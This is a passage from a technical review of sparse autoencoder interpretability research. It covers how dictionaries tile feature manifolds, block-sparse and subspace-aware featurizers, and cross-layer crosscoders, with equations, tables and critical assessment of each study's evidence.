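Keeping the error to at most 0.1 requires 32 latents, since $\sin(\pi/32)$ is about 0.098 and $\sin(\pi/31)$ is just over 0.101. Covering a manifold with many latents, each active on a small part of it, is called tiling.

If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly. Each point lies on or between two neighbouring directions, so it is a sum of non-negative multiples of them. A plain ReLU encoder without biases can't compute those multiples for three directions, but it can for four directions arranged in two opposite pairs. One pair represents the positive and negative parts of the first coordinate, and the other pair represents those of the second.

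The exact solutions can still have a higher training loss than approximate ones. The table gives averages over the circle. The loss includes an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda = 0.1$ and assumes no shrinkage of the activations.

| Dictionary | Latents active | Mean squared error | Mean total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 evenly spaced | 1 | 0.003 | 0.998 | 0.103 |
| 4 in opposite pairs | at most 2 | 0 | 1.273 | 0.127 |
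| 3 at 120 degrees | at most 2 | 0 | 1.654 | 0.165 |

Reconstructing a point from two directions gives a larger L1 penalty than using one direction that points straight at it, because the two coefficients sum to more than the single one. The 32 tiles therefore do better than the four-latent solution whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.012. They also do better under a penalty on the number of active latents, since they use one instead of two. The incentive is much the same in absorption, where a more specialised latent avoids the penalty for a second active one.

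### When tiling crowds out rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Of the dictionaries they show, with 4, 8 and 24 latents, the wider ones covered the circle with more latents, each active on a smaller part of it, and had slightly lower total loss. The loss could keep falling until dozens of latents covered the circle. In a real dictionary, those latents might then be unavailable for other features.

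Their model treats training as a division of $N$ latents among the features. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents, then the best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second.

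If an on-off feature has a single direction, its first latent removes most of the loss and a second doesn't reduce it further. A dictionary with $N$ latents therefore represents the $N$ most common features, and widening it adds rarer ones. If a feature is a manifold, each additional latent may still reduce the loss a little. When the manifold is very common, this small reduction occurs so often that it can lower the total loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent would.

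How bad this gets depends on two rates. Suppose that the probability of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. A small $\beta$ means that tiling goes on paying slowly for a long time. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

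$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold and the rest were on-off, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Some of Olah's "dark matter" could therefore be features that a dictionary misses because common manifolds have used up its latents.

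Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Every point on those spheres had the same length, as if the feature were always equally intense. When they let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which is the four-latent solution above in the case of a circle.

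A likely reason is that a ReLU latent needs a threshold to produce a narrow tile, and whether a vector passes that threshold depends on its length as well as its direction. A latent with a threshold of 0.98 activates within about 11 degrees of its direction when the vector has length 1, within about 61 degrees at length 2, and never at length 0.5. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity the more realistic case and call this result probably the strongest argument against their own worry.

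The evidence from real dictionaries is inconclusive. Dense tiling should give many latents a near-parallel neighbour, but very few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had one, and in the dictionary examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. A dictionary for Inception-v1, an image network, did contain many close neighbours, but these may just be duplicates.

The value of $\alpha$ is not well known either. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly the activation frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank. But in their model the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make $\alpha$ negative. They leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way.

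### Manifolds inside Llama

Bhalla and colleagues work mostly at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose research centres on curved representations. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents the general case, with examples ranging from the days of the week to a tree of life inside a genomic model.

Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that vary mainly in one respect, such as the temperature, a person's age, the year or the code for a colour. They recorded activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and plotted them with principal component analysis. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-like surface with hue changing around it. Nearby points had similar meanings.

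Shapes like these are weak evidence by themselves, because prompts that differ in only one quantity could trace a curve even if the network didn't use it. So they also tested whether positions on the curve affect the output. They divided the temperatures into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each, and marked evenly spaced points on the lines between neighbouring averages. They then shifted one prompt's activation to each point in turn, had the model complete a sentence, and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning", which changed smoothly and in the expected order. In later work on steering, Goodfire reports a close match between the geometry of the activations and that of the model's behaviour, including in a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill.

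Steering shows that the model uses something in the subspace the curve occupies, but not that it is a single feature. Several one-dimensional features that vary together would also trace a curve, and moving from one average to the next would change them all at once.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

A dictionary can preserve a manifold without having any unit for it, because good reconstruction keeps every point roughly in place. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ask how the latents divide up the work. A dictionary captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents $S^*$ rebuilds every point on it to within a chosen error $\varepsilon$:

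$$\Big\| \mathbf{m} - \sum_{i \in S^*} f_i(\mathbf{m})\, \mathbf{d}_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{m} \in \mathcal{M}$$

The group may contain no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. The latents then act like coordinate axes.

The alternative is tiling, which comes in two forms. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, with little overlap. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, their patches overlap heavily, and there are many more latents than dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the worst case for interpretation, because neither a single latent nor a small group has a clear role.

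They prove that capture follows for a manifold in $k$ dimensions if the dictionary already contains $k$ latents whose directions span exactly the right subspace, it reconstructs the manifold well, and the cosine similarity between any two latents is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. This bound is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a manifold in three dimensions. The theorem also assumes an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time for each activation and allows negative values, which no SAE encoder does.

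These conditions are hard to meet. Any dictionary with two nearly parallel latents fails the last one. A circle centred on zero poses a more basic problem, because latents that can't go negative need at least three directions in the plane to cover it, and among any three directions in a plane, some pair has a cosine similarity of at least 1/2 in absolute value. The theorem shows that capture is possible in principle but gives little reason to expect it from an ordinary SAE.

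The synthetic test used 48 known manifolds, six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments. Each input was a sum of points from four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents, with K from 3 to 25, and measured how well a small group of latents could rebuild each manifold. The score was best near K = 4. The manifolds shattered when fewer latents were active, and dilution set in when many more were.

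That peak is lower than we would expect from the definition of capture. The manifolds in the test occupy about 2.6 dimensions each on average, so an input with four of them should need ten or eleven active latents. The best-scoring dictionaries have only four, or one per manifold, so they can't have fully captured all the manifolds on a typical input.

Dilution is relevant to the view that training causes splitting. Peng and colleagues found that allowing more active latents removed splitting in their embedding models. For a circle, allowing two active latents instead of one also removes the need for 32 tiles. But in the synthetic test, raising the limit on active latents too far replaced narrow tiles with redundant, overlapping ones and did not produce whole features.

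For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, nested and two kinds of TopK dictionaries, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then rebuilt each manifold from a growing group of its most useful latents. Averaged over manifolds and dictionary types, reconstruction quality kept rising until the group had many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, then levelled off. Bhalla and colleagues describe the groups under dilution as often ten times larger than the number of dimensions, whereas the need for opposite pairs might explain only a factor of two. Because the average includes nested dictionaries, it doesn't show whether they fragment manifolds less than the others.

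Individual latents each responded to a stretch of a manifold, and their responses were smooth and overlapping. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. Each label is correct for its own part of the range, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to one scale.

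The latents for years are harder to interpret. Most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues compare these to the tuning curves of neurons, where many cells with overlapping ranges jointly encode a position. But separate one-dimensional features for digits and decades would produce the same pattern, and such features are plausible because years are written in digits.

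The manifold view could also explain why latents are unstable. If many tilings cover a circle equally well, two training runs can arrive at different ones. When Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries of different types, the decoder directions and the activations on random text matched poorly, but the activations on points from a given manifold matched well. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, since any dictionary that reconstructs the points accurately must also preserve their arrangement. The evidence would be stronger if the latents of known one-dimensional features were stable across the same dictionaries.

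They similarly argue that steering with a single latent is often unreliable because pushing along one direction moves the activation off the curve. Under Olah's scaling condition, though, pushing along a ray should only intensify what is already there. Templeton and colleagues got recognisable effects by fixing single latents at several times their maximum, so the explanation can't cover every case.

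### Grouping latents after training

If a dictionary scatters a manifold over many latents, researchers might still be able to group those latents. Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped latents whose decoder directions were similar. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similarity is a poor guide to which latents belong together, because latents that capture the same manifold may be perpendicular, like coordinate axes, and latents on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions.

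They group latents by when they are active. Counting how often two latents activate together isn't enough, because a latent that is almost always active coincides with everything, and two unrelated latents may both follow a third. So they borrow the Ising model from physics, which describes magnets as many small units that each point up or down and influence one another. They set $s_i = +1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, and fit the distribution

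$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other given all the other latents, and it is zero if they don't.

The sign of the couplings between latents shows how the dictionary has divided a manifold. Couplings are positive under capture, where the latents are active together, and negative under shattering, where one latent's activity rules out the others. Dilution gives a mixture of both. A clustering algorithm looks for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign, and a further check keeps only the groups whose activations vary in a few dimensions.

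On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds best when 8 to 16 latents were active, close to the ten or eleven that should be needed to capture them fully. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings separated the three groups clearly, but decoder similarity did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well as the couplings, so this small test doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra work.

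When applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found an unexpected manifold that seems to encode how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The evidence for this is the shape the group traces and the texts that activate it, which is weaker than the steering evidence for temperature.

Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping method a workaround, and it works least well on real dictionaries, where it is most needed. Capture and shattering both leave clean groups, but real dictionaries show dilution, in which positive and negative couplings partly obscure the groups. Some latents also respond to more than one thing, which further blurs the boundaries between groups.

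Replacing directions with landmarks, which are stored points on the manifold, doesn't solve the problem either. A landmark dictionary rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks, so when several features are present, each landmark has to represent a whole combination, such as a cold Tuesday. Seven days and ten temperatures would need 70 landmarks, while separate lists would need 17. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if a second feature is always present at some minimum strength, every accurate landmark for the combination lies at least about that far from the first feature's manifold. With a sum of directions, one can still recover the day by adding up its latents and leaving out those for the temperature. Newer designs, such as the block-sparse featurizers of Fel, Kowal and Byun, therefore keep the sum but let each term vary within a subspace of several dimensions.

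## Dictionaries whose units are groups of directions

If a feature fills a plane or a three-dimensional subspace, an obvious fix is to build the dictionary from multi-dimensional units. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls its version a block-sparse featurizer, where each block is a small group of directions that are active or inactive together. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers have applied sparsity to groups of variables since at least 2006.

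### From the assumed source of activations to a penalty

Fel and colleagues treat a dictionary's design as a hypothesis about how activations are generated. They start with the model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, and also assume that each manifold lies in a linear subspace of only $b$ dimensions. Each feature is present with probability $\pi$, independently of the others. When present, it is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume $V$ within its subspace. The activation also contains random noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

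Under these assumptions, the most probable code for an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is the one that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_g \mathbf{D}_g^\top \mathbf{z}_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{D}_g$ is a matrix whose $b$ rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\mathbf{z}_g$ lists the $b$ coordinates of the feature's position. An active block adds a penalty of $\lambda$ wherever the point lies, so covering a circle with many narrow units no longer reduces the penalty if one block can represent the whole plane. The penalty is higher for rarer features and for larger balls, so these features must improve the reconstruction more to justify a block.

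The derivation supports subspaces better than manifolds. A circle occupies only the rim of a disk, but the model treats the middle as equally likely. A block therefore records where a point lies in its subspace, and the researcher still has to work out the shape that the points trace.

### How a block is selected and read

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, as it is for single directions, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. The one they use most is the Grassmannian version. Each block first projects the activation onto its own subspace:

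$$\mathbf{z}_g = \gamma\, \mathbf{D}_g \mathbf{x}$$

All blocks share the learned number $\gamma$. The dictionary then keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $\mathbf{z}_g$ and sets the rest to zero, much as a TopK dictionary does with single latents. The decoder adds up the contributions $\mathbf{D}_g^\top \mathbf{z}_g$ of the selected blocks. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping the directions within each block perpendicular. An extra loss term trains the best of the unselected blocks to reconstruct the error left by the selected ones.

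For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1, 0), with one block covering the first two coordinates and another covering the last two. With $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 1$, the blocks have lengths 5 and 1, so the dictionary keeps only the first and returns (3, 4, 0, 0). If that block holds the circle of days, its length of 5 gives the feature's strength and its angle of about 53 degrees gives the day. The coordinates are allowed to be negative because a ReLU would confine each block to a cone within its subspace.

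The other two versions learn the encoder separately from the decoder. The "vanilla" version still keeps the $k$ longest blocks. The "group lasso" version subtracts a learned threshold from each block's length and drops any block whose length reaches zero. With a threshold of 1, the code (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which shortens it from 5 to 4 and keeps its angle the same. The group lasso loss also includes a penalty on the total length of the blocks.

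The axes inside a block have no meaning, since rotating them and the coordinates together gives the same reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore interpret a block using its length and a principal component analysis of its contributions. Treating length as strength reintroduces Olah's scaling condition, so it would lead to misinterpreting a disk-shaped feature.

### Tests on synthetic data and image models

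Fel and colleagues checked the blocks against known features using synthetic data. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved manifolds, and made each input the sum of four features. They then matched each feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's variance that block explained. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A TopK dictionary of single directions scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents for each feature as the feature had dimensions.

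The true features of a real network are unknown, so the comparison on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, used description length, including the bits needed for the remaining error. Grouping directions reduces the number of bits needed to specify which units are active. With three directions per block, choosing 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while choosing the same 48 directions individually out of 12,288 would take about 449.

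The Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, at every dictionary width and sparsity Fel and colleagues tried. But these comparisons held the number of blocks fixed, so a dictionary with three-dimensional blocks also had three times as many directions as the SAE it was compared with. The description length counts the extra numbers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. For the vanilla version, the best block size was between one and three, and a block size of one is an ordinary dictionary of single directions. They note that the minima were shallow and put more trust in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular size.

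They also studied InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found neurons and latents that each respond to curves at a narrow range of orientations. A single 16-dimensional block was active at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activation circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A test with a single circle plus random noise put only 0.04% of the variance in each of the second and third planes, so the extra loops probably come from the network. These loops may also explain why some curve neurons respond equally to orientations 180 degrees apart.

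Fel and colleagues searched DINOv3 for blocks that follow lighting. They rendered twelve three-dimensional objects while moving a simulated sun. For all twelve, the length of one block followed the amount of sunlight on the object, and another block followed the volume of shadow. They expect an SAE to divide lighting among many latents, but they report no measurement of this. They also moved the activation of SDXL, an image generator, around inside blocks for things such as pretzels and hats. The generated images varied smoothly, but the evidence consists of examples.

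Single blocks detected ImageNet classes better than single latents. The comparison somewhat favours blocks, because each detector could use its own direction within a block, whereas a latent has only one direction.

### Why single directions multiply

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two mathematical reasons why an ordinary dictionary splits a multi-dimensional feature. The first is geometric. Take a feature that fills $d$ dimensions and whose vectors all have length $t$, and allow the dictionary at most $q$ active latents for it. If $q$ is smaller than $d$, rebuilding every vector to within an error $\varepsilon$ needs at least

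$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-q)/q}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The reason is that $N$ latents form roughly $N^q$ groups of size $q$, and each group can accurately rebuild only a fraction of about $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-q}$ of the possible vectors. With one active latent and an error of a tenth of the length, the bound is of the order of 10 latents for a feature in two dimensions, 100 in three and 10,000 in five.

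This exponential growth occurs only if the dictionary can use fewer than $d$ latents at once for the feature. If it can use $d$ at once and activations can be negative, $d$ perpendicular directions reconstruct the feature exactly.

The second reason is that the L1 penalty favours tiling a circle, even when the dictionary already contains those perpendicular directions. Suppose a feature fills a plane, the activation is (0.71, 0.71), and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the total activation. Using both axes gives a loss of about 0.131. Adding a third latent along the diagonal lowers it to 0.095. The L1 penalty leaves a small error on each axis, and along the diagonal these errors add up to more than the penalty for activating the new latent. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a dictionary with the correct axes and a spare latent is therefore never at the minimum of this loss if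 the penalty is small enough.

They argue that adding latents would keep reducing the loss until the latents covered the whole feature at a spacing set by the penalty, which would again take exponentially many latents. The proof covers only the first step, and real dictionaries appear to split features much less. When they clustered latents with related directions in published dictionaries for two open language models, the median cluster had 2.2 latents per dimension for GPT-2 and 1.7 for Mistral-7B.

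A synthetic experiment supports the geometric condition. Each input combined four of 256 features, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions. When a TopK dictionary could use 64 latents per input, or 16 per feature on average, it used about two per dimension, as opposite pairs of non-negative latents require, and so 32 for a 16-dimensional feature. When it could use only 32 latents per input, it used 647 for a 16-dimensional feature, and the variance explained within that feature fell from 93% to 47%.

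So a dictionary of single directions can avoid extreme splitting if it has enough active latents. The stronger argument for groups is that they identify which latents belong to the same feature, which a dictionary of single directions still doesn't do.

### Groups of directions in language models

The subspace-aware autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi works much like the vanilla block-sparse featurizer. Its encoder has no ReLU, and it keeps the groups with the longest codes. It adds a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the matrix that maps an activation to a group's contribution. These values measure how strongly the group uses each of its dimensions, so dimensions that contribute little should shrink to zero.

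Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a single feature in isolation, with a wide enough group and a moderate penalty, loss is lowest when one group represents the whole feature. For example, if the feature has variance 1 in each dimension and the penalty weight is 0.5, one group gives a loss of about 0.44 per dimension. Two groups that each handle a random half of the inputs give 0.75, because both are penalized for representing the same subspace. The result assumes that the feature's vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and that only one group is active. Dalili and Mahdavi say they have not yet extended it to noisy mixtures of features and practical training.

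They also claim that groups need less training data. This would save a lot of time, because collecting activations for a million tokens of Mistral-7B took about 197 seconds, compared with about 8 for the autoencoder's own computation. Their bound for groups grows with the square of the feature's dimension, whereas their bound for single latents grows exponentially. But the bound for groups has large constants. For an error of 0.1 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with $C$ set to 1, it is the lower bound of the two only for features of about seven dimensions or more. The theory therefore doesn't establish that groups need less data for features of two to four dimensions.

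The autoencoder used half the training tokens of published dictionaries and was half as wide. On Mistral-7B, it explained 98.6% of the variance with 80 active numbers per token, while the published dictionary explained 96.7% with 285. On GPT-2, the two were nearly equal at the same L0.

A second comparison on GPT-2 matched the dictionaries for width, training data and L0. The table gives mean absorption in per cent (lower is better) on the first-letter test and on a similar test of ten families of related concepts. BatchTopK is a TopK dictionary that shares its limit across a batch of inputs.

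| Dictionary | Letters, L0 = 60 | Letters, 120 | Letters, 240 | Families, 60 | Families, 120 | Families, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Nested | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Subspace-aware | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

On letters, groups had a clear advantage only at an L0 of 120. On families they did better throughout, but that test compared a group of six directions with a single latent, and a group has more ways to stay active across a family. A fairer test allowed each method six numbers to identify which member of a family was present. At an L0 of 120, accuracy was 86% with one group and 69% with the best ordinary dictionary.

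However, when reconstructions from smaller dictionaries with an L0 of 60 replaced GPT-2's activations, the model kept 97.3% of its predictive performance with groups and 99.2% with TopK. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that blocks are a poor match for language, where features may be hierarchical or change over time. The GPT-2 results suggest that groups can still help with language, at least for families of related words.

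### Splitting and merging between blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version under conditions that should have suited it. Each synthetic example again contained four of 128 features, none of which needed more than three dimensions, and the dictionary had 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active at a time. The blocks' average recovery score was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. When the features tended to occur together, the best grouping method's score fell to 0.59, while the blocks' score stayed at 0.77.

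They then trained ten dictionaries that differed only in their random initialization. A single block almost always captured each line segment, sphere, helix or torus. Other shapes were captured by one block in some runs and split between two in others. Every feature was captured by one block in at least one run. Correlations between features had little effect on the amount of splitting.

Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't remove the splits. Allowing more active blocks made them worse, and with eight active, every feature was split. The two blocks sharing a feature usually took nearly perpendicular parts of it instead of neighbouring patches. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs and found that both blocks began to specialise in the same feature early in training and then moved apart. They suspect that each block learns from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces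 its differences from the other, but they say they don't fully understand the process. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem wouldn't rule out these splits even if its penalty were present, because it describes the lowest possible loss and training can settle at a higher one.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, prevents overlapping blocks from being active together. After a warm-up of about 16 passes through the data, the method considers the blocks on each input from longest to shortest. If a block's overlap with one already accepted exceeds 0.1, the method skips that block and gives the accepted one a win. Two blocks that share a feature must then each learn to rebuild it alone, so they become more alike. Once their overlap exceeds 0.5, the block with more wins permanently takes precedence over the other.

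On the data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. But the rule treats overlap as a sign of duplication, and different features can have overlapping subspaces in a network in superposition. The rule might suppress one of them, and the synthetic test doesn't show how often that would happen in a real network. Splitting is clearly common in real networks, though. With ordinary block selection on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, Jerpelea and Ananthram found most features divided among several blocks and had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see their effect.

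Some blocks had the opposite fault and contained up to three separate one-dimensional features, which fit into a three-dimensional block without loss of accuracy. The block's length then does not show which of them is present.

### Choosing the block size

Both faults make block size the most important choice a researcher must make in advance. A block that is too large can take in unrelated directions, and a feature that is too large for one block must be split across several. In the synthetic test of Dalili and Mahdavi, a dictionary with blocks of width 8 captured an 8-dimensional feature in one block, but it needed two blocks for features of 12 or 16 dimensions and explained only about 84% of their variance.

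The right block size also depends on how many dimensions the curve in activation space spans, which can be far more than the number of quantities it represents. The orientation of a curve in an image is a single angle, but the InceptionV1 block needed six dimensions to capture the three planes that carried 89% of its variance. A two-dimensional block fitted to the main circle would have captured only 59%.

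Fel and colleagues suggest giving blocks more dimensions than they need and measuring how many they use. In DINOv3, one measure, the stable rank, levelled off at about three even for 16-dimensional blocks, and they conclude that the average feature has roughly three dimensions. But the stable rank gives little weight to weaker dimensions. By another measure, the effective rank, the same blocks used more than 60% of their dimensions, or about ten. Neither measure shows whether those dimensions belong to one feature or to several that share a block.

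Dalili and Mahdavi also start with groups larger than needed and rely on their penalty to shrink them. In a test with groups of width 10, the penalty reduced the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above the correct value of 1. For eight-dimensional features, the effective rank barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9, and stayed close to the correct value of 8.

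The best group width also depends on the feature. In GPT-2, with an L0 of 30, reducing the width from 6 to 2 allowed 15 active groups instead of 5. Absorption of first letters fell from 14.9% to 7.7%, but absorption of concept families rose from 7.9% to 19.3%.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried the natural solution, mixing block sizes, but couldn't make it work. They gave a dictionary 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three. Selecting blocks by length favoured the largest, which capture more of any vector. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size favoured the smallest. A three-dimensional block that perfectly captures a point of length 1 then scores only 0.58, so any single direction within about 55 degrees of the point scores higher. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension also failed, as did replacing TopK with JumpReLU. By their measurements, the correct assignment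 would have had a lower loss, but once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long stretch of training.

### Blocks shared by two models

Jerpelea and Ananthram also extended blocks to the crosscoder, a dictionary that rebuilds several sets of activations from one shared code. They used activations from two different models, $A$ and $B$. The encoder sums contributions from both models, keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms, and passes them to a separate decoder for each model.

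This design has its own merging problem because a single block can combine unrelated features from the two models. In an ordinary crosscoder, each latent sends the same number to both decoders, so it can't easily represent one feature found only in $A$ and an unrelated one found only in $B$. A block can represent both because the two decoders can use different coordinates within it. This happened often in a synthetic test.

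To reduce such collisions, Jerpelea and Ananthram reserved some blocks for each model and shared the rest. They trained a crosscoder on DINOv3 and CLIP with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model, then compared it with dictionaries trained on each model alone. The crosscoder recovered 82% of the blocks in the DINOv3 dictionary, mostly in the part reserved for DINOv3, but only 53% of those in the CLIP dictionary, mostly in the shared part. They leave open whether CLIP's visual features are largely a subset of DINOv3's or are just harder to recover.

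## The view that features span layers

Crosscoders can compare two models, as with DINOv3 and CLIP, but Anthropic researchers first proposed them for features that extend over several layers of one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) argues that a dictionary should cover many layers at once. If a feature extends over ten layers, ten SAEs will each find a fragment or a copy of it, whatever their width and sparsity. A crosscoder latent can span all of those layers, though it still has only one direction in each.

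### Joint computation and persistence

Cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute a feature jointly, is one reason to expect features that span layers. Two neighbouring layers work almost like two halves of one wider layer, because both add their outputs to the same residual stream, although the later layer also receives what the earlier one wrote. If a computation takes one step and the network has more layers than it needs, training could divide that step between the neurons of both layers. A dictionary trained on the output of either layer would then find only part of the feature.

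The other reason is that once a layer has written a feature to the residual stream, the feature stays there until a later layer cancels it, so SAEs at later depths learn it again. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit, meaning a set of features that interact to produce a result. Features 1 and 2 are present by layer $L$. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, for example with a logical "and", into feature 3, and all three features are still present at layer $L+4$. SAEs trained on each layer would need 13 latents, because features 1 and 2 are each present at five depths and feature 3 at three. In a diagram of these latents, most arrows would only connect a feature to its copy one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, with features 1 and 2 leading to feature 3.

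Joint computation and persistence are separate reasons to use the method. Joint computation is a claim about how the network works, and it could be false. Even if every feature were computed in a single layer, persistence would still justify merging duplicate latents, because it follows from how the residual stream is built. The hypothetical circuit includes both, since two MLPs build feature 3 together and later layers then carry it along.

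### The crosscoder's equations

A latent reads from a layer if its encoder uses that layer's activations, and it writes to a layer if its decoder helps to rebuild them. Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for one token. The encoder adds up contributions from all the layers:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} \mathbf{w}_i^{\ell} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\ell} + b_i\Big)$$

The decoder then rebuilds each layer from the same list of activations, with a separate direction $\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}$ for each latent in each layer:

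$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{b}^{\ell} + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}$$

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction has changed. An older method by Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers and required each feature to have the same direction in every layer.

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and penalises each activation in proportion to the summed lengths of the latent's decoder vectors:

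$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\mathbf{x}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}\|$$

Lindsey and colleagues use the sum of the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, rather than the length of those vectors joined end to end into one vector, which might seem more natural. They prefer the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. With an activation of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, a latent with decoder vectors of length 1 in two layers adds 2 to the loss, the same as two single-layer latents would. With the joined length, it would add only about 1.41.

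The sum also keeps latents out of layers where they contribute little. If a latent has a vector of length 1 in one layer, adding a vector of length 0.1 in another raises the sum by 0.1 but the joined length by only about 0.005. Lindsey and colleagues still suggest the joined length for researchers who don't need layer-specific latents or a comparison with SAEs, because it gives a better tradeoff between total error and the number of active latents.

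They describe three versions, which differ in where a latent may read and write:

- An acausal crosscoder, as in the equations above, reads from every layer it covers and rebuilds all of them.
- In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps to rebuild that layer and all later ones.
- In a strictly causal crosscoder, each latent reads at one point and predicts only what the network computes after that point, such as the outputs of later MLPs.

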